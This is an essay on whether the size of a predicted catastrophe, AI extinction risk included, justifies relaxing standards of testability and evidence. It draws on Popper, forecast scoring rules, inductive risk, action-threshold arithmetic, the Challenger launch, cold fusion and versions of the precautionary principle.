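# Whether high stakes justify exempting risk predictions from ordinary standards of testability

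## Testability, evidence and stakes: what is in dispute

Scientists routinely ask what would show each other's theories to be wrong, and anyone who warns of a catastrophe that has never happened soon faces the same question. Philosophers, scientists and policy makers disagree about whether the demand for an answer should be just as strict when the predicted harm is very large. Some defenders of such warnings say the harm is too great to wait for tests. Some critics say great harm makes tests more necessary, because the measures demanded are costly and can do damage of their own. People have argued about this over particle colliders, epidemics, wars and asteroids, and much of the debate now concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

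In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a defence of AI on the site of his venture-capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, called it a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen said the idea that AI may kill everyone was non-scientific. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asked. "What would falsify the hypothesis?" The only reply he reported getting was that nobody can prove it won't happen, and he complained that people were calling for bans, and even airstrikes on data centres, on that basis.

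The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, took the opposite side from Andreessen, though he was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that had told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the worse the possible damage, the less evidence people should require before taking a risk seriously. The "bar" in his title is the amount of evidence required. The stakes are the size of the harm if the event happens, set against the cost of preventing it.

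*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into separate premises, and to sort those premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. It collected 209 conclusions on existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Opposing speakers rarely contradicted each other about current facts, but disagreed about forecasts and causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample, and the sorting relied on language models, though two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. If the finding holds more widely, the dispute is about forecasts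 and causal claims, which are the hardest to check.

### Popper's criterion

The word "falsify" in Andreessen's question goes back to Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Vienna-born philosopher who wanted to distinguish science from everything else. He proposed that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces the proposal to a logical asymmetry. A thousand white swans do not prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. One unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out, failing to find one in one place does not rule out finding one elsewhere.

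Popper's favourite example of a theory that took risks was Einstein's general relativity. It implied a definite figure for how far the light of distant stars would shift in passing the sun, Newtonian mechanics implied a different one, and Arthur Eddington went and measured the shift during the eclipse of 1919. At least one of the two theories had to fail. Psychoanalysis was Popper's example of the opposite. If a man drowns a child, the analyst can speak of repression, and if he rescues the child, of sublimation, so that no behaviour counts against the theory. (Adolf Grünbaum later objected that Freud had in fact named observations that would refute him, which suggests that one should read a theory closely before calling it unfalsifiable.)

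Popper also wanted the parties to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation. Otherwise, supporters can always adjust a theory after the event. He thought this had happened to Marxism, which began with definite predictions about where revolutions would break out. When they broke out elsewhere, its supporters made excuses. Some adjustments can be tested, though. When nineteenth-century astronomers saw Uranus stray from the path predicted by Newton's laws, they kept the laws and supposed that there was an unseen planet. They worked out where it should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper approved, since the search could have failed. Imre Lakatos doubted that a failed search would have made astronomers reject Newton's laws. He thought they would first have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt in the way.

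Popper did not think that unfalsifiable claims are false, or even meaningless. Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it. On Popper's account, it became scientific when later astronomers worked out how to test it. So a warning that is "non-scientific" in Popper's sense may still be true, and may become scientific if someone finds a way to test it.

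Popper also distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Science mostly supplies conditional predictions. It yields long-range prophecies only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, such as the solar system. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses, but in Popper's view nobody can predict revolutions in the same way. By that standard, forecasting an asteroid's path is much more like predicting an eclipse than forecasting AI is, because AI's future depends on what people will discover and decide. A warning such as "if developers build a system like this, it will resist being switched off" is conditional, so it at least has the right form for a test.

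### Untestable in principle, untestable in practice

A claim is testable in principle if some possible observation would count against it. It is testable in practice if somebody can make that observation safely and in time for the decision. Many claims about catastrophes are testable only in principle. For example, a full nuclear exchange would test the claim that nuclear war would ruin harvests across the world, but the test itself would be catastrophic. Other tests would take too long. A government that has to decide this week whether to evacuate a coast cannot wait generations for a proper test, as astronomers could with Copernicus's theory.

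The wording of a prediction can determine whether it is testable. "It will happen some day" means that the event occurs at some time, however late. It has the same form as the claim that a unicorn exists somewhere, with time in place of space. If the event has not happened by 2050, or by 2500, a believer can say that it is still to come, so no date can refute the prediction. A single occurrence would, however, refute the prediction "It will never happen."

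The flat denial of a catastrophe is therefore more falsifiable in form than the open-ended warning. This gives the sceptic only a limited advantage, because the only observation that would refute "AI will never destroy humanity" is the destruction of humanity, which would leave nobody to acknowledge the error. The reply that Andreessen complained of, "you can't prove it won't happen", doesn't help the believer either. Nobody can conclusively prove a universal negative, even that there is no perpetual motion machine, so the reply is true of both real and imaginary dangers.

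A prediction with a date can be refuted. "It will happen by the end of 2040" is false if the event has not happened by then. A forecaster who then moves the date to 2050, and later to 2060, without explaining what was wrong with the reasoning is shielding the prediction from refutation, as Popper accused the Marxists of doing with their theory.

### How outcomes can count against a probability

Careful forecasters usually give a disaster a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2040, rather than say that it will happen. Such a forecast is compatible with either outcome. Strictly, a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent.

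A single disaster can still be strong evidence against a low estimate of its probability. Price recalls that managers at NASA put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. A safe launch is little help in deciding between them, because its probability is 99.999 per cent on the managers' figure and 99 per cent on the engineers'. Even on the engineers' figure, a run of launches without a loss becomes improbable (about 5 per cent) only after about 300 launches. One loss is much stronger evidence, since it is a thousand times more probable if the engineers are right. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, a manager could have blamed bad luck without contradicting himself, but the loss would have been very improbable on his figure. Years without a rare disaster are therefore weak evidence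 about its probability, and strong evidence comes only after the disaster has happened.

Different events can substitute for repeated launches in testing a forecaster. Suppose that someone gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated events. If the figure is right, we should expect about ten of them to happen, and the chance of more than twenty is less than one in a thousand. If forty happen, the forecaster was wrong by any reasonable statistical standard, although somebody has to choose that standard and the result doesn't logically contradict the forecast. The events need to be unrelated because forty bank failures in one financial crisis are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty.

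Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 per cent chance, about a tenth of them happen. If it rains on a third of days, someone who forecasts a one-in-three chance of rain every morning is calibrated but does not help anyone tell which days will be rainy. People who compare forecasters therefore use scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known and that also give better scores for telling rainy days from dry ones.

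The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which came out of meteorology in 1950. The penalty for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average penalty. The logarithmic score instead uses minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both, as written here. Here are two invented forecasters and five invented events.

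| Event | Happened? | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's Brier penalty | B's Brier penalty | A's log penalty | B's log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 95% | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2 | no | 10% | 5% | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 3 | no | 30% | 5% | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 4 | yes | 60% | 0.1% | 0.160 | 0.998 | 0.51 | 6.91 |
| 5 | no | 20% | 5% | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
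| Average | | | | 0.068 | 0.202 | 0.28 | 1.42 |

B does better than A on four of the five events but loses overall, because B gave event 4 almost no chance and it happened. If it hadn't, B would have won easily, so five events are far too few to rank anyone.

The two rules also penalise B's mistake differently. If B had given event 4 a chance of 2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the Brier penalty would have dropped only from 0.998 to 0.960, while the logarithmic penalty would have dropped from 6.91 to 3.91. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible if it then happens. The choice of rule therefore matters for tail risks, meaning harmful events of very low probability, where the dispute may be entirely about whether the chance is one in fifty or one in a thousand.

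Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and announces *p*, the expected Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating a danger to get attention, or playing it down, makes the expected score worse. But forecasts can only be scored on events whose outcomes are known, and nobody can build up a record of forecasting human extinction. A forecaster's record has to come from other events, and how far that record supports the extinction forecast is a separate question.

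### Four decisions and three kinds of exemption

How much evidence is enough depends on what it is meant to justify. A warning can lead people to investigate, take precautions, believe that the danger is real, or compel others to change what they do, and each response has its own standard of evidence. An investigation that finds nothing costs some staff salaries. A precaution, such as postponing a launch, costs more, mostly to those who chose it. Belief is separate from precaution, since a householder can insure against fire without believing that the house will burn. Compulsion, by a ban or by force, imposes the consequences of a mistake on people who may never have accepted the warning.

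Price borrows two cases from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show how widely standards of evidence can differ. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, to miss as few real ones as possible. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. A mistake in either place can ruin a life, but the doctors are taking a precaution for the patient's sake, while the court is deciding whether to use force against the defendant.

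Andreessen objects mostly to compulsion. Price writes mostly about taking a risk seriously, which sounds more like investigation. But he also sets a standard for precautions when he offers commercial aviation's accident rate, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk to accept from AI.

"Exempting" a prediction from the usual standards is also ambiguous. It may mean accepting less of the ordinary kind of evidence, as when an airline grounds its fleet after finding two cracked parts instead of waiting for twenty. This is different from acting on a low probability, because an estimate of 1 per cent can rest on very thorough evidence. It may mean accepting a different kind of evidence, such as a known mechanism, a partial test or specialists' judgement, where nobody can run repeated trials. Price defends this, saying that risk managers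 often have to extract their probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments and that the Shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. Or it may mean that nothing anyone could observe, now or later, would lower the speaker's confidence. Andreessen believes he is facing this last kind of exemption, and Popper thought he had found it in psychoanalysis.

People in this dispute often argue past each other because they have different decisions in mind and claim or reject different exemptions. For example, one person may want governments to fund research because specialists are worried, while another accepts this but denies that the same worry supports a ban. They disagree about when compulsion is justified, but could agree entirely about what is testable. Other disagreements are harder to resolve, such as whether expert judgement can justify restricting a whole industry when no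 outcome has ever shown the experts right or wrong on the matter.

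## The argument that greater harm lowers the bar for action

Price takes his low bar from ordinary safety management, where people watch for ways that things could go badly wrong, including unlikely ones. He thinks commentators forget to do the same partly because the rule has no familiar slogan like "correlation is not causation", which anyone who works with data has heard and has no excuse for forgetting. He proposes "Big bang, low bar" as the slogan.

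Airlines and hospitals already apply the rule to familiar dangers, through cockpit checklists and triage procedures. New dangers are harder to handle because there are no past accidents on which to base a checklist, so Price falls back on rules of thumb. In Price's view, decision makers should listen to the people whose training or experience makes them better judges. They should expect those people to bring bad news, and expect anyone whose plans or budget would suffer to attack those who bring it.

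Leading AI researchers stand on both sides of the debate about extinction, but Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the danger aside. They have to show that it is improbable enough to ignore given its size, and they have to allow for the chance that they are mistaken. Price replies that anyone who finds this unfair has not understood risk management.

### The cost of being wrong

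The argument is much older than the debate about AI. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) observed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be. We would want high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk.

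In Rudner's drug example, the high stakes raise the bar because the hypothesis is that the drug is safe. Setting a high bar for "this is safe" is the same policy as setting a low bar for "this may be dangerous". High stakes call for less evidence only for the conclusion that would do less harm if it were wrong.

Heather Douglas, whose work Price draws on, argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that we hold people responsible for considering the harm their errors might cause, which is why the law punishes reckless driving even when nobody gets hurt. She considers whether society might excuse scientists from this duty so that they can concentrate on the truth, but concludes that they should meet the same standard as everyone else.

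Her opposite cases, the emergency room that treats many people with healthy hearts and the court that frees some guilty defendants, follow the same rule. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed danger. If the danger has probability *p*, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from acting and *pM* from not acting. Acting is therefore better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, doctors should examine anyone whose chance of having one is above 1 per cent. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

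### The action threshold

Most precautions against a disaster have a price that somebody pays whether or not the danger is real, and they remove only part of the danger. Suppose that a loss *L* has probability *p*, and that a precaution costing *C* removes a fraction *e* of that probability. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *e*)*pL*, and the precaution itself costs *C*. The precaution is worth taking when

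*C* + (1 − *e*)*pL* < *pL*

which simplifies to *C* < *epL*, or

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. (It is the previous rule in different letters. A false alarm wastes *C*, and a missed danger forgoes a saving of *eL* − *C*.)

For example, suppose that spending 1 billion dollars on a precaution would halve the chance of a 10 trillion dollar loss. The threshold probability is 1 billion divided by 5 trillion, which is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. At that probability the expected loss is 2 billion dollars, and halving it saves 1 billion, which equals the cost of the precaution. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the precaution reduces the expected loss by 5 billion dollars. Changing the cost, the size of the loss or the effectiveness of the precaution can move the threshold substantially.

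| Cost of precaution | Share of the risk removed | Possible loss | Precaution pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | one half | $10 trillion | 1 in 5,000 |
| $1 billion | one half | $100 trillion | 1 in 50,000 |
| $100 billion | one half | $10 trillion | 1 in 50 |
| $1 billion | one hundredth | $10 trillion | 1 in 100 |

The table puts numbers to Price's principle. The first two rows show the bar falling as the possible loss grows. The third shows that a more burdensome precaution raises it again, so the same danger can justify a light measure but not a heavy one. Someone who wants to compel others also has to count in *C* the burden on them, including the benefits they would forgo.

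The calculation assumes that every loss can be measured on one scale and that a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 dollars is equivalent to losing one dollar for certain. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy insurance, and allowing for this would lower the threshold further. If *L* can grow without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, and almost any imagined catastrophe would seem to justify a precaution. This difficulty is known as Pascal's mugging.

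### Cold fusion and the price of paying attention

Investigating a possibility usually takes fewer resources than any other response to it, so it should have the lowest threshold. Price tested the idea on an unusual example, in which the disaster would be to miss something good. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that in experiments with palladium they had detected more heat than chemistry could explain, which they attributed to nuclear fusion near room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and "cold fusion" became a standard example of bad science.

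Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, says that cold fusion fell into a "reputation trap". Scientists who look at the evidence with an open mind risk their own reputations, so few of them look, and the field stays disreputable. He thinks this is irrational, because a fruitless search would waste some time and money, while ignoring a real effect would deprive the world of a source of clean energy. He compares this to hungry sailors, for whom missing an island can be as deadly as hitting an iceberg. In his view, a 5 per cent chance of success would uncontroversially deserve serious attention, and his critics were wrong to assume a much lower chance without studying the recent work.

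The threshold formula suggests that even 5 per cent is more than he needs. Google spent about 10 million dollars looking for the effect. Suppose that a working device would be worth 1 trillion dollars, and that a project of that size had a one in ten chance of finding the effect if it existed. The project would be worth its cost if the probability that cold fusion is real were above 1 in 10,000. These values are invented, but anyone who thinks the search was a waste of money has to say which of them is badly wrong.

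The Google team found no evidence of the effect. One null result is not decisive, and the team said it had not reached the conditions in which the effect might occur, but the result should still lower the probability that the effect is real. If someone begins at 5 per cent, and a search that would have found a real effect half the time finds nothing, the probability should fall to about 2.6 per cent. If five such searches find nothing and their errors are unrelated, it should fall below 0.2 per cent. People can take a prediction seriously on weak evidence and still eventually drop it, but only if they count failed searches as evidence against it.

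Price's own bets show that the low bar is little help in judging whether a claim is true. Several critics bet him at long odds that neither of the inventors Andrea Rossi and Robert Godes would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years. In 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not done so, and that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with a financial backer. He was more hopeful about Godes, and he later gave at least 80 per cent credence to the claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet. The high value of clean energy gave him a good reason to look at all these devices, but it did not make any of them more likely to work. To judge whether they worked, he relied on test reports and on the reputations of the people who had made them.

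### The *Challenger* launch

Price's example of a danger, rather than an opportunity, is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned his managers of the danger in a memo about six months earlier, saying that people could die.

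The day before the launch, forecasters predicted temperatures below freezing. Boisjoly and four colleagues concluded that launching would be too dangerous, and they argued for hours from their data. As Price recounts from interviews on American public radio, Thiokol's managers at first agreed and formally recommended a delay. NASA officials on a conference call then objected. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, and Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and told NASA to launch.

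The shuttle had no means of saving its crew, so there was little room for disagreement about the size of the loss, only about its probability. The decision to launch could depend on which of Feynman's two figures was used, the engineers' 1 in 100 or the managers' 1 in 100,000. Suppose that a day's delay would have cost 1 million dollars and removed the danger, and that losing the shuttle and its crew counts as a loss of 5 billion. The threshold for delaying is again 1 in 5,000. At 1 in 100,000 the delay is a waste of money, while at 1 in 100 it is worth fifty times its cost. Neither figure was specific to that cold morning, for which the engineers would presumably have given a much higher one.

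Price blames the officials for treating their experts with disdain, and this seems fair. A delay would have done little harm, and the people asking for it had designed the part they expected to fail. But the case supports a low bar only for warnings of this kind. The engineers had identified a component, a mechanism and a condition in which the mechanism would operate, and they supported their warning with data rather than by appealing to the seven lives at risk. Price concedes that the link between the experts and the danger is much less direct for AI, because the systems that cause most concern do not exist yet. He adds that NASA at least had a committee to weigh the warning, whereas the institutions for AI had yet to be created when he wrote.

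### Should scientists report only probabilities?

Rudner's argument seems to make ethical judgments part of scientific reasoning. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that it does so only because Rudner wrongly assumed that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. In his view, scientists can report how probable each hypothesis is and let others combine that probability with the harm that errors would cause.

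Jeffrey had a good reason to want this division, because one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and an error can do more harm in some than in others. If a batch of medicine may be contaminated, we would want much more confidence in its purity before giving it to children than before giving it to laboratory mice. The scientist who tests the batch may not know where it will go. If she announces that it is pure, she has chosen one threshold for everyone. If she reports a 1 in 1,000 chance of contamination, the children's doctor can refuse the batch and the mouse laboratory can use it. In the formula above, the scientist would supply *p*, and perhaps *e*, while the public or its representatives would decide how to value *C* and *L*.

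Rudner had anticipated something like this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 1,000 accepts another hypothesis, that this figure is right, and must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a statement about it, just as feeling cold is different from concluding that one is cold. This seems right for a private state of mind, but a published figure is different because somebody decided to stop collecting data and publish it, and other people will act on it.

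Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists make many small choices long before they have a probability to report. In a toxicity study on rats, for example, a pathologist has to decide whether a doubtful patch on a slide of liver tissue is a tumour. Calling doubtful patches tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous than calling them healthy. Nobody could use a report that passed on every such doubt, with a list of alternatives for each slide, instrument reading and statistical model.

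In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her argument concerns how advisers must report their results. Suppose a ministry's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", and an adviser's estimate lies on the border between low and medium. The adviser has to tick one, and it is hard to see how she could choose without thinking about what would happen if she were wrong.

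These answers show that nobody can keep judgments about how bad an error would be entirely out of a risk estimate, but not that an estimate should go up because the harm would be large. Rudner and Douglas let the consequences of error influence how much evidence to demand, but neither treats those consequences as evidence. Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore still a reasonable aim, even if no scientist can follow it perfectly. An adviser who has resolved her doubtful cases in one direction can at least say so, so that others can correct for it.

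### Whether precaution should guide belief

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, rejects precaution as a rule for choosing actions but defends it as a rule for forming beliefs. He says people assessing risks should prefer a false positive to a false negative, because wrongly believing that a substance is hazardous is seldom disastrous, while wrongly believing that it is safe can be catastrophic.

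Peterson's objection to precaution in decisions is partly logical. Under his minimal precautionary rule, if two acts could end in equally bad deaths, we should prefer the one less likely to do so. Peterson holds that this conflicts with standard principles of rational choice. By one of those principles, if an act becomes slightly worse in some minor respect, such as causing more fevers and fewer headaches, some reduction in the chance of death would exactly make up for it. The precautionary rule allows no exact balance, because even the smallest reduction in the chance of death settles the choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* replies that the argument fails because some of Peterson's premises are false. The dispute does not affect the action threshold, which trades cost against risk and so allows exact balances.

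Peterson's *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* examines the distinction between action and belief through a decision by Swedish drug officials in 1999. An international study had produced reassuring results about the painkiller metamizole, which can in rare cases cause agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. The officials decided to believe that those results did not apply to Swedes, perhaps because of some unknown genetic difference, and took the drug off the market. In Peterson's account, once they held that belief they could hardly have acted differently.

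But the officials could have withdrawn the drug without that belief. They could have said that there was, for instance, one chance in five that Swedes were at greater risk, and that this was enough because patients could take other painkillers. A belief adopted out of caution in one decision also affects others. Officials who thought that Swedes react differently to drugs would have a reason to doubt later foreign trials, and people could die if the officials doubted one showing that a new drug saves lives.

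Peterson acknowledges that scientists would usually rather miss a truth than accept a falsehood, because they build later discoveries on earlier beliefs, and one mistake leads to others. He answers that risk assessors have a different aim, to protect people. But other officials and researchers use risk assessments for purposes the assessors did not foresee, so a mistake in an assessment can still lead to mistakes elsewhere.

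When a belief is expressed as a probability, shading it to reflect the size of a possible loss counts that loss twice. Suppose the evidence in the earlier example, where the billion-dollar precaution had a threshold of 1 in 5,000, supports a probability of 1 in 20,000. The precaution would then remove an expected loss of 250 million dollars, a quarter of its cost. An adviser who is worried about the size of the disaster reports 1 in 2,000 to be on the safe side, and the minister approves the spending because that figure is above the threshold. She has applied the threshold correctly, but she had already used *L* to set it, and the adviser raised *p* for the same reason. She cannot correct for this unless the adviser tells her about it.

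Peterson's other example, a drug trial in London in March 2006, also seems to work better without the shading. Six healthy volunteers received a new antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time, and all of them became critically ill. Peterson thinks that if the organisers had believed the drug to be dangerous until science showed otherwise, they would have dosed the volunteers one by one. They probably would have, but even a low, honest estimate of the danger would have justified doing so, because waiting to see how the first volunteer reacted had little downside and could have spared the other five. A firm belief that the drug was dangerous might instead have stopped the trial, and Peterson thinks such trials should go on.

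A milder position changes only how much evidence people need before they accept a claim. *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* (Juzaszek, 2025) illustrates it with a well-known example from the philosopher Keith DeRose. A man remembers that his bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, he can say he knows the bank will be open this Saturday. If an important cheque will bounce unless he pays money in, he should go and make sure, although his evidence is the same.

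Juzaszek applies the idea to legislators. He quotes the philosopher Stephen John, who proposes that policy makers should demand more evidence for a claim when acting on it wrongly would do great harm, and less when failing to act would do great harm. John's example is "mad cow disease" in 1990s Britain, when the government had to decide whether to accept that the cattle disease was linked to a fatal human one. Accepting the link could mean slaughtering millions of cattle, while rejecting it could mean more human deaths. Juzaszek's own example is a border agency judging an asylum claim. The harm to a genuine refugee whom the agency turns away is a reason to accept less evidence, but fear of a public backlash if it admits many people on false claims is, in Juzaszek's view, a political reason to demand more.

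John's rule has the same structure as the one for doctors and juries, and it avoids the double counting as long as "accept" means "act on, in this decision". A jury that acquits a defendant has not established his innocence, and an employer would not rely on the verdict when hiring him as a security guard. Problems arise when a government accepts a claim in order to take one precaution and other people then repeat the claim as a scientific finding.

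### Where the probability comes from

The derivation of the threshold proves that anyone who agrees that expected costs matter cannot dismiss a warning merely because the disaster is unlikely. A probability of one in 1,000 is low, but in the billion-dollar example it is five times the threshold. To that extent, Price is right that many critics ask for too much. But the loss *L* appears only in the threshold, so doubling it halves the probability needed to justify a precaution but provides no evidence that the actual probability is that high.

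The fraction *e* also needs evidence. People who warn of a disaster sometimes argue at length that it could happen and then assume that their remedy would work. If the billion dollars removes a hundredth of the risk instead of half, the threshold rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100. If the remedy makes the disaster more likely, no probability of disaster justifies it.

A low threshold also makes it harder to tell whether *p* exceeds it. It would take about 300 safe Shuttle launches to cast doubt on a risk of 1 in 100. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 15,000 repetitions of a dangerous procedure without a disaster to cast doubt on a risk of 1 in 5,000. Nobody has such a record for a new virus or a new kind of AI system, so the estimate has to rest on mechanisms, models and judgement. Price accepts this, but the chance of an error in any of them may be much higher than 1 in 5,000.

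Peterson distrusts averaging experts' estimates when they disagree. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, explains why with the example of two doctors who put the chance that a treatment works at 30 and 90 per cent. The average, 60 per cent, hides the disagreement and suggests that the evidence favours the treatment. Peterson would instead let decision makers believe whatever at least some of the experts believe. Elkin objects that decision makers could then pick one expert and discard the other, and he proposes that they keep both figures.

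On the invented costs for *Challenger*, that would mean keeping both 1 in 100, which is above the threshold of 1 in 5,000, and 1 in 100,000, which is below it. One rule Elkin suggests is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here means delaying the launch. Another is to act only on what every expert's figure supports, which here gives no answer. The first rule always bases the decision on the most alarming estimate, so a sufficiently alarming false estimate can force any precaution that has some effect.

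The alternative is to examine both estimates. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one, which is hard to believe of any rocket. The engineers should be able to say which past flights or tests of the seals support their figure of 1 in 100, and what result would persuade them that it was too high.

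## How small or speculative a risk can be and still count

The action threshold falls towards zero as the possible loss grows. For a disaster a million times worse than the 10 trillion dollar loss in the earlier example, the threshold for the billion-dollar precaution falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 5 billion. Nobody can show that a sufficiently strange disaster is less likely than that, so people seem able to justify the precaution under this formula just by describing a terrible enough disaster. People who defend precaution therefore have to say which possibilities are too improbable, or too poorly supported, to count.

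### Versions of the precautionary principle

Governments began to write precaution into their agreements after some serious mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger to people's lungs because it was unproven, and by the time it was proven, it was often too late to prevent the damage. Countries around the North Sea adopted a version of the precautionary principle in 1987 to control pollution. Philosophers most often quote the versions from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration and from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread in the United States.

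*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on an analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition sets how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy is what they should then do. Changing any part produces a different principle.

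| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | A catastrophe | The catastrophe is possible | Take the proposed precaution |

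The Rio version requires very little. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company can comply without taking any precautions, as long as it doesn't give scientific uncertainty as its excuse. The Wingspread version requires more but doesn't specify who should act or what they should do. "Precautionary measures" could mean giving up the activity, making an accident less likely, limiting the damage, or setting up a scheme to repair it afterwards. These measures differ greatly in cost, so a warning that justifies a repair fund may not justify a ban.

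### When mere possibility is enough

Manson constructed the catastrophe principle to show what happens when the knowledge condition is as weak as it can be. Suppose a government is considering banning a new genetically modified crop. It is possible that the crop would spread and ruin the food supply, but also that a new plant disease will appear which only this crop can resist.

| | The crop would ruin the food supply | Only the crop could save the food supply |
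|---|---|---|
| Allow the crop | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Ban the crop | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Under the catastrophe principle, the first column implies that the government must ban the crop, and the second implies that it must not. The principle requires only that a danger be possible, and both dangers are, so it leads to a contradiction. If the government had evidence that the first danger has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the second a chance of 1 in a million, the choice would be easy, but the government would then be relying on evidence rather than mere possibility.

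Manson's objection is modeled on a famous reply to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they doubt that God exists, because belief requires little sacrifice and the reward could be infinite. Turner and Hartzell read the wager as a precaution against eternal punishment. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, there may be a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to protect themselves, which would make belief as dangerous as unbelief.

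The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same problem in ordinary regulation. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) considers a strong version of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein objects that this version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". For example, strict testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones, and a country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

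One of Sunstein's cases has enough numbers to show how regulators might escape the paralysis. American officials were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over 200 million dollars a year. In the worst case, the old limit was killing more than 100 people a year, but the new one might save as few as six. The expense could also cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from 7 million to 50 million dollars, which implies between 4 and about 29 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't vouch for any of these estimates, and researchers dispute whether the effect exists at all. If the new limit saves 100 people a year, it prevents more deaths than it causes on any of the estimates. If it saves six, whether it does so depends on which estimate is right. Better estimates could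 therefore settle the choice, but the strong precautionary principle cannot, because there is a risk of death either way.

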